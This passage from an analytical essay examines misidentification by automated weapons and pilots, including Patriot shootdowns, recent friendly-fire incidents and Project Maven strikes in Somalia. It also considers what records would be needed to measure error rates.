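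Secrecy also distorts what people know about the causes. The United States supplies most of the detailed cases partly because it publishes more than most countries, but it still withholds a good deal. The Defense Science Board released only a summary of its secret report on Patriot. Hawley's phrase "fascination with and blind faith in technology" apparently comes from secret inquiry reports, and without it most outsiders would not know how strongly the investigators had worded their findings. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that a new version of Patriot's software performed better against some threats and worse against others, but gave the details only in a classified report from April 2013.

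Official vocabulary can also make cases harder to find. On 6 December 2026 the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", according to the Associated Press report *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). Anyone who searches later documents for the old term will miss cases. The new term also covers only attacks on American or allied forces, so an attack on an airliner would need another label.

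For many public cases, nobody outside the armed forces knows how automated the weapon was. In the 13 cases that involved missile systems, guns or lasers, the weapon was definitely or probably in manual mode five times and in supervised mode twice. Its mode in the other six is unknown. Manual mode would account for 11 of the 13 cases if all six were manual, but only five if all six were supervised. The comparison therefore can't show which mode had more mistakes, let alone which is more dangerous per use.

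### Mistakes by pilots

An error rate for an automated weapon would be of limited use without a rate for people doing the same job with less automation, and nobody has published that human rate. But pilots have also attacked their own side in several incidents where no automated battery identified targets for them.

The deadliest of these happened over northern Iraq in 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters after a visual identification, killing 26 people (Newdick 2026, *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*).

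Newdick mainly discusses the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. US Central Command (CENTCOM) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine soon reported suspicions that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot the jets down. TWZ (2026) relays a report, based on three people who knew of the initial findings, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets.

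A video supports the story of the Kuwaiti fighter. Nobody had confirmed that it was authentic when Newdick wrote about it, but it appears to show the F/A-18 and a burning F-15E close together. The damage to the tail of one F-15E also fits a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. At that distance the pilot could probably see the target. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a pilot might conceivably launch such a missile by accident once, but not three times. The former pilot's best guess was that ground controllers had described the jets as hostile and that the Kuwaiti pilot had "seen what he wanted to see", though even this seemed barely plausible.

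Later accounts differ on the cause. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) states in May, without qualification, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot the jets down. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists them only as lost to friendly fire, and Toropin still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences in December. Neither government appears to have published the findings of an inquiry. The fighter explanation is much better supported, but why the pilot fired remains unknown.

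On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman, close to the Strait of Hormuz, after Iranian forces had threatened ships in the area with drones and missiles. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. Two days later CENTCOM said the preliminary cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes the statement at length. An anonymous official confirmed to Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet.

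It is unclear from the published statements whether a weapon hit the F-16, which aircraft fired, what weapon it used or how the target was identified. The aircraft that fired probably had a pilot on board, but the statements don't quite establish this. The full investigation was still under way on 6 December.

These incidents show that mistaken engagements would not disappear if people did the identifying. They can't show whether pilots make such mistakes more or less often than Patriot crews do, because they are all failures, and nobody counted how often, for example, a Kuwaiti pilot looked at an American jet and held fire.

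Fighters also use a good deal of automation. The former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that in a close fight the radar forms a track almost at once, points the missile's heat sensor at it and displays a cue when the shot is possible. The missile then homes by itself. The pilot's main remaining tasks are to decide what the target is and whether to pull the trigger.

A fairer test would show two groups of missile crews the same simulated air traffic, but give only one group the computer's labels. Researchers could count both the friendly aircraft each group shot down and the incoming missiles it failed to stop. The simulation would not reproduce the fear of a real attack.

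### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Researchers can also compare periods before and after an armed force adopts a new tool. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after the adoption of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose AI finds people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and other data. The Intercept published the study with Airwars, which records civilian harm in war. Maven helps staff find targets but does not fire weapons, so these strikes fall outside the 20 cases. The study is still useful here because it has a denominator, the number of strikes.

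Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the study on Airwars' site, compares Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven reached a base in Somalia, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The first three columns below use the figures in Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which is total deaths divided by total strikes.

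| Measure | Before | After | After divided by before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 or more |

The increase in the number of strikes accounts for most of the additional deaths. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike explains the other 19.

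The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is rather weak. The fractions in the last row imply about nine harmful strikes out of 64 before Maven and a little over 30 out of 153 afterwards. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in four.

#### Other explanations for the rise

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not kill or injure civilians, although the White House would not confirm it. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these changes.

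It is unclear how much the rules changed in practice. Informed Comment (2018) reports that General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded US forces in Africa, said in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty standard. If he did, looser protection of civilians is a weaker explanation for the deaths. But Waldhauser no longer had to clear strikes with the White House, and that alone could have led to more strikes.

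Official strike counts suggest that much of the increase came too early for Maven to have caused it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) gives 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. It also quotes a statement that strikes had tripled since 2016, which implies about 15 or 16 that year. On those figures, the number more than doubled in 2017, when Maven was absent until December, and rose by about a third in 2018. Maven may have contributed to the later rise, since one of its purposes is to find more targets faster.

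The death counts are also disputed. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) said that al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting, had used old or doctored footage and had pressured local people into making false claims. Experts told The Intercept that the military might be counting more dead civilians as fighters. Airwars' use of minimum figures protects against some exaggeration, but it doesn't help if witnesses or journalists became more likely to report deaths between one period and the next.

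The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. If Maven contributed to only 15 of the 153, the other 138 are evidence about American policy rather than AI. Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible". The conclusion that there is no evidence of Maven reducing harm is fair and a reasonable answer to advocates who say that AI has made strikes more accurate. The article's headline is literally true, but it suggests that Maven caused the deaths, which the data don't support.

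A comparison with Yemen might have helped distinguish between some of these explanations, because parts of Yemen received the same designation. If Maven was not in use there, a similar rise in deaths per strike would suggest that the rules were the cause, while a much smaller rise would make Maven a more likely cause. Such studies are becoming harder for Somalia. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM acknowledged 106 strikes there between January and early December 2026, but stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

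#### Two disputed strikes

Maven's role in one strike in Syria is public. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State near Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. Outsiders therefore know that AI was used in the attack, but not whether the military would accept that it was a mistake.

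By contrast, the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, early in the 2026 war killed many children, but AI software's part in choosing the target is disputed. The software might have recommended the site, displayed an old entry that people had never corrected, or had nothing to do with it. Only the target file and the software's logs could settle this, so it would be premature to count Minab as either an AI failure or a purely human one.

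### Do old failures predict new ones?

Nearly all the cases involve software with hand-written rules, such as Patriot's limits for the speed and angle of a missile. Newer weapons increasingly use neural networks, which learn their criteria from examples. The only weapon in these cases likely to have used one is the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, and its known error was in navigation. Any conclusion about whether the older record applies to newer weapons therefore rests more on argument than on data.

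Hawley's 2007 analysis gives good reasons to think that some of it does. Hawley traces the Patriot shootdowns to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators. Patriot's developers had paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, or whether people could reasonably perform them. Over some 25 years, the crew's job gradually changed from operating the weapon to supervising it, but training and staffing did not keep up. These problems do not depend on whether the computer uses written rules or a neural network.

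Hawley also reports that Patriot's developers had tried to fix its misclassifications with more technology, including more artificial intelligence, but that the computer and crew together remained too unreliable. That AI was very different from today's neural networks, so its failure is only modest evidence that newer AI would fail too. The problems with crews also persisted as the software changed. A decade after the Iraq war, DOT&E still found Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

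Hawley's evidence has a weakness, though. The team started from two failures and looked backwards, because the general who commissioned the work wanted to know how the Army had got into a situation where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. The nine successful engagements involved much the same software, training and habits, so comparing crews that did and did not make mistakes would strengthen Hawley's explanation. The explanation does have some independent support, because tests had shown the misclassification problem before the war.

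The argument against transferring lessons from older systems to learned ones is that learned systems make different mistakes. Engineers can look up the limit that made Patriot label a Tornado as a missile and work out which other jets would meet it. A neural network has no such limits to look up, so its developers often can't say in advance which changes in a scene will cause errors. According to Manson's book, Project Maven's first models detected objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%. A network can also learn to use details, such as an airliner's shape, that a rule based on speed and angle ignores, so it may avoid some of the old mistakes.

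Of the findings in the table, rates are the least applicable to other systems. The Patriot test that DOT&E described shows that a new version of a system can perform better than the old one against one threat and worse against another. Retraining a network can change its behaviour at least as much. Patriot's 18% rate is therefore no basis for predicting how a new drone will perform, and is of little use for predicting how the current Patriot will perform.

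Crews' habits are the part of the record most likely to carry over, as long as there is a crew. For a drone that sends nothing back, old homing torpedoes and missiles are probably a closer precedent than Patriot, even though their sensors were far cruder, because their operators also had to choose an area and accept whatever target the weapon found there.

### What somebody would have to count

To calculate real rates, an armed force would need to record the following for each type of weapon:

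- How many friendly, civilian and hostile objects came within range, and for how many hours the weapon was switched on in each mode.
- Every label of "hostile" or "missile" that the computer gave, what the object turned out to be, and what the crew did about it.
- The mode at the moment of firing, and whether a person or the computer made the last decision.
- The version of the software, because a rate for one version may not apply to the next.
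- Real attacks that the weapon missed. Otherwise a system that never fires would get a perfect score.
- The same information for crews who do the job with less automation, in similar traffic.

Modern systems already record much of this electronically, although working out afterwards what each object really was would take a lot of work. Armed forces can legitimately keep some of it secret because an enemy could exploit a published detection rate. They could still let an independent body see the full data and publish rounded totals after a few years.

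Shootdowns alone would not be enough even then. Suppose one system shoots down one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 flights and another only one in 40,000. Researchers would need about a million friendly flights past each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test. That is about 24 times as many flights as the coalition flew in Iraq in 2003. False labels that a crew corrects in time are presumably far more common than shootdowns, so researchers could detect a difference much sooner by counting them.

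The repository of near misses and failures proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill would help, because near misses show how crews catch errors. But readers could not calculate a failure rate from it unless the Pentagon also recorded how often the same weapons worked without incident.
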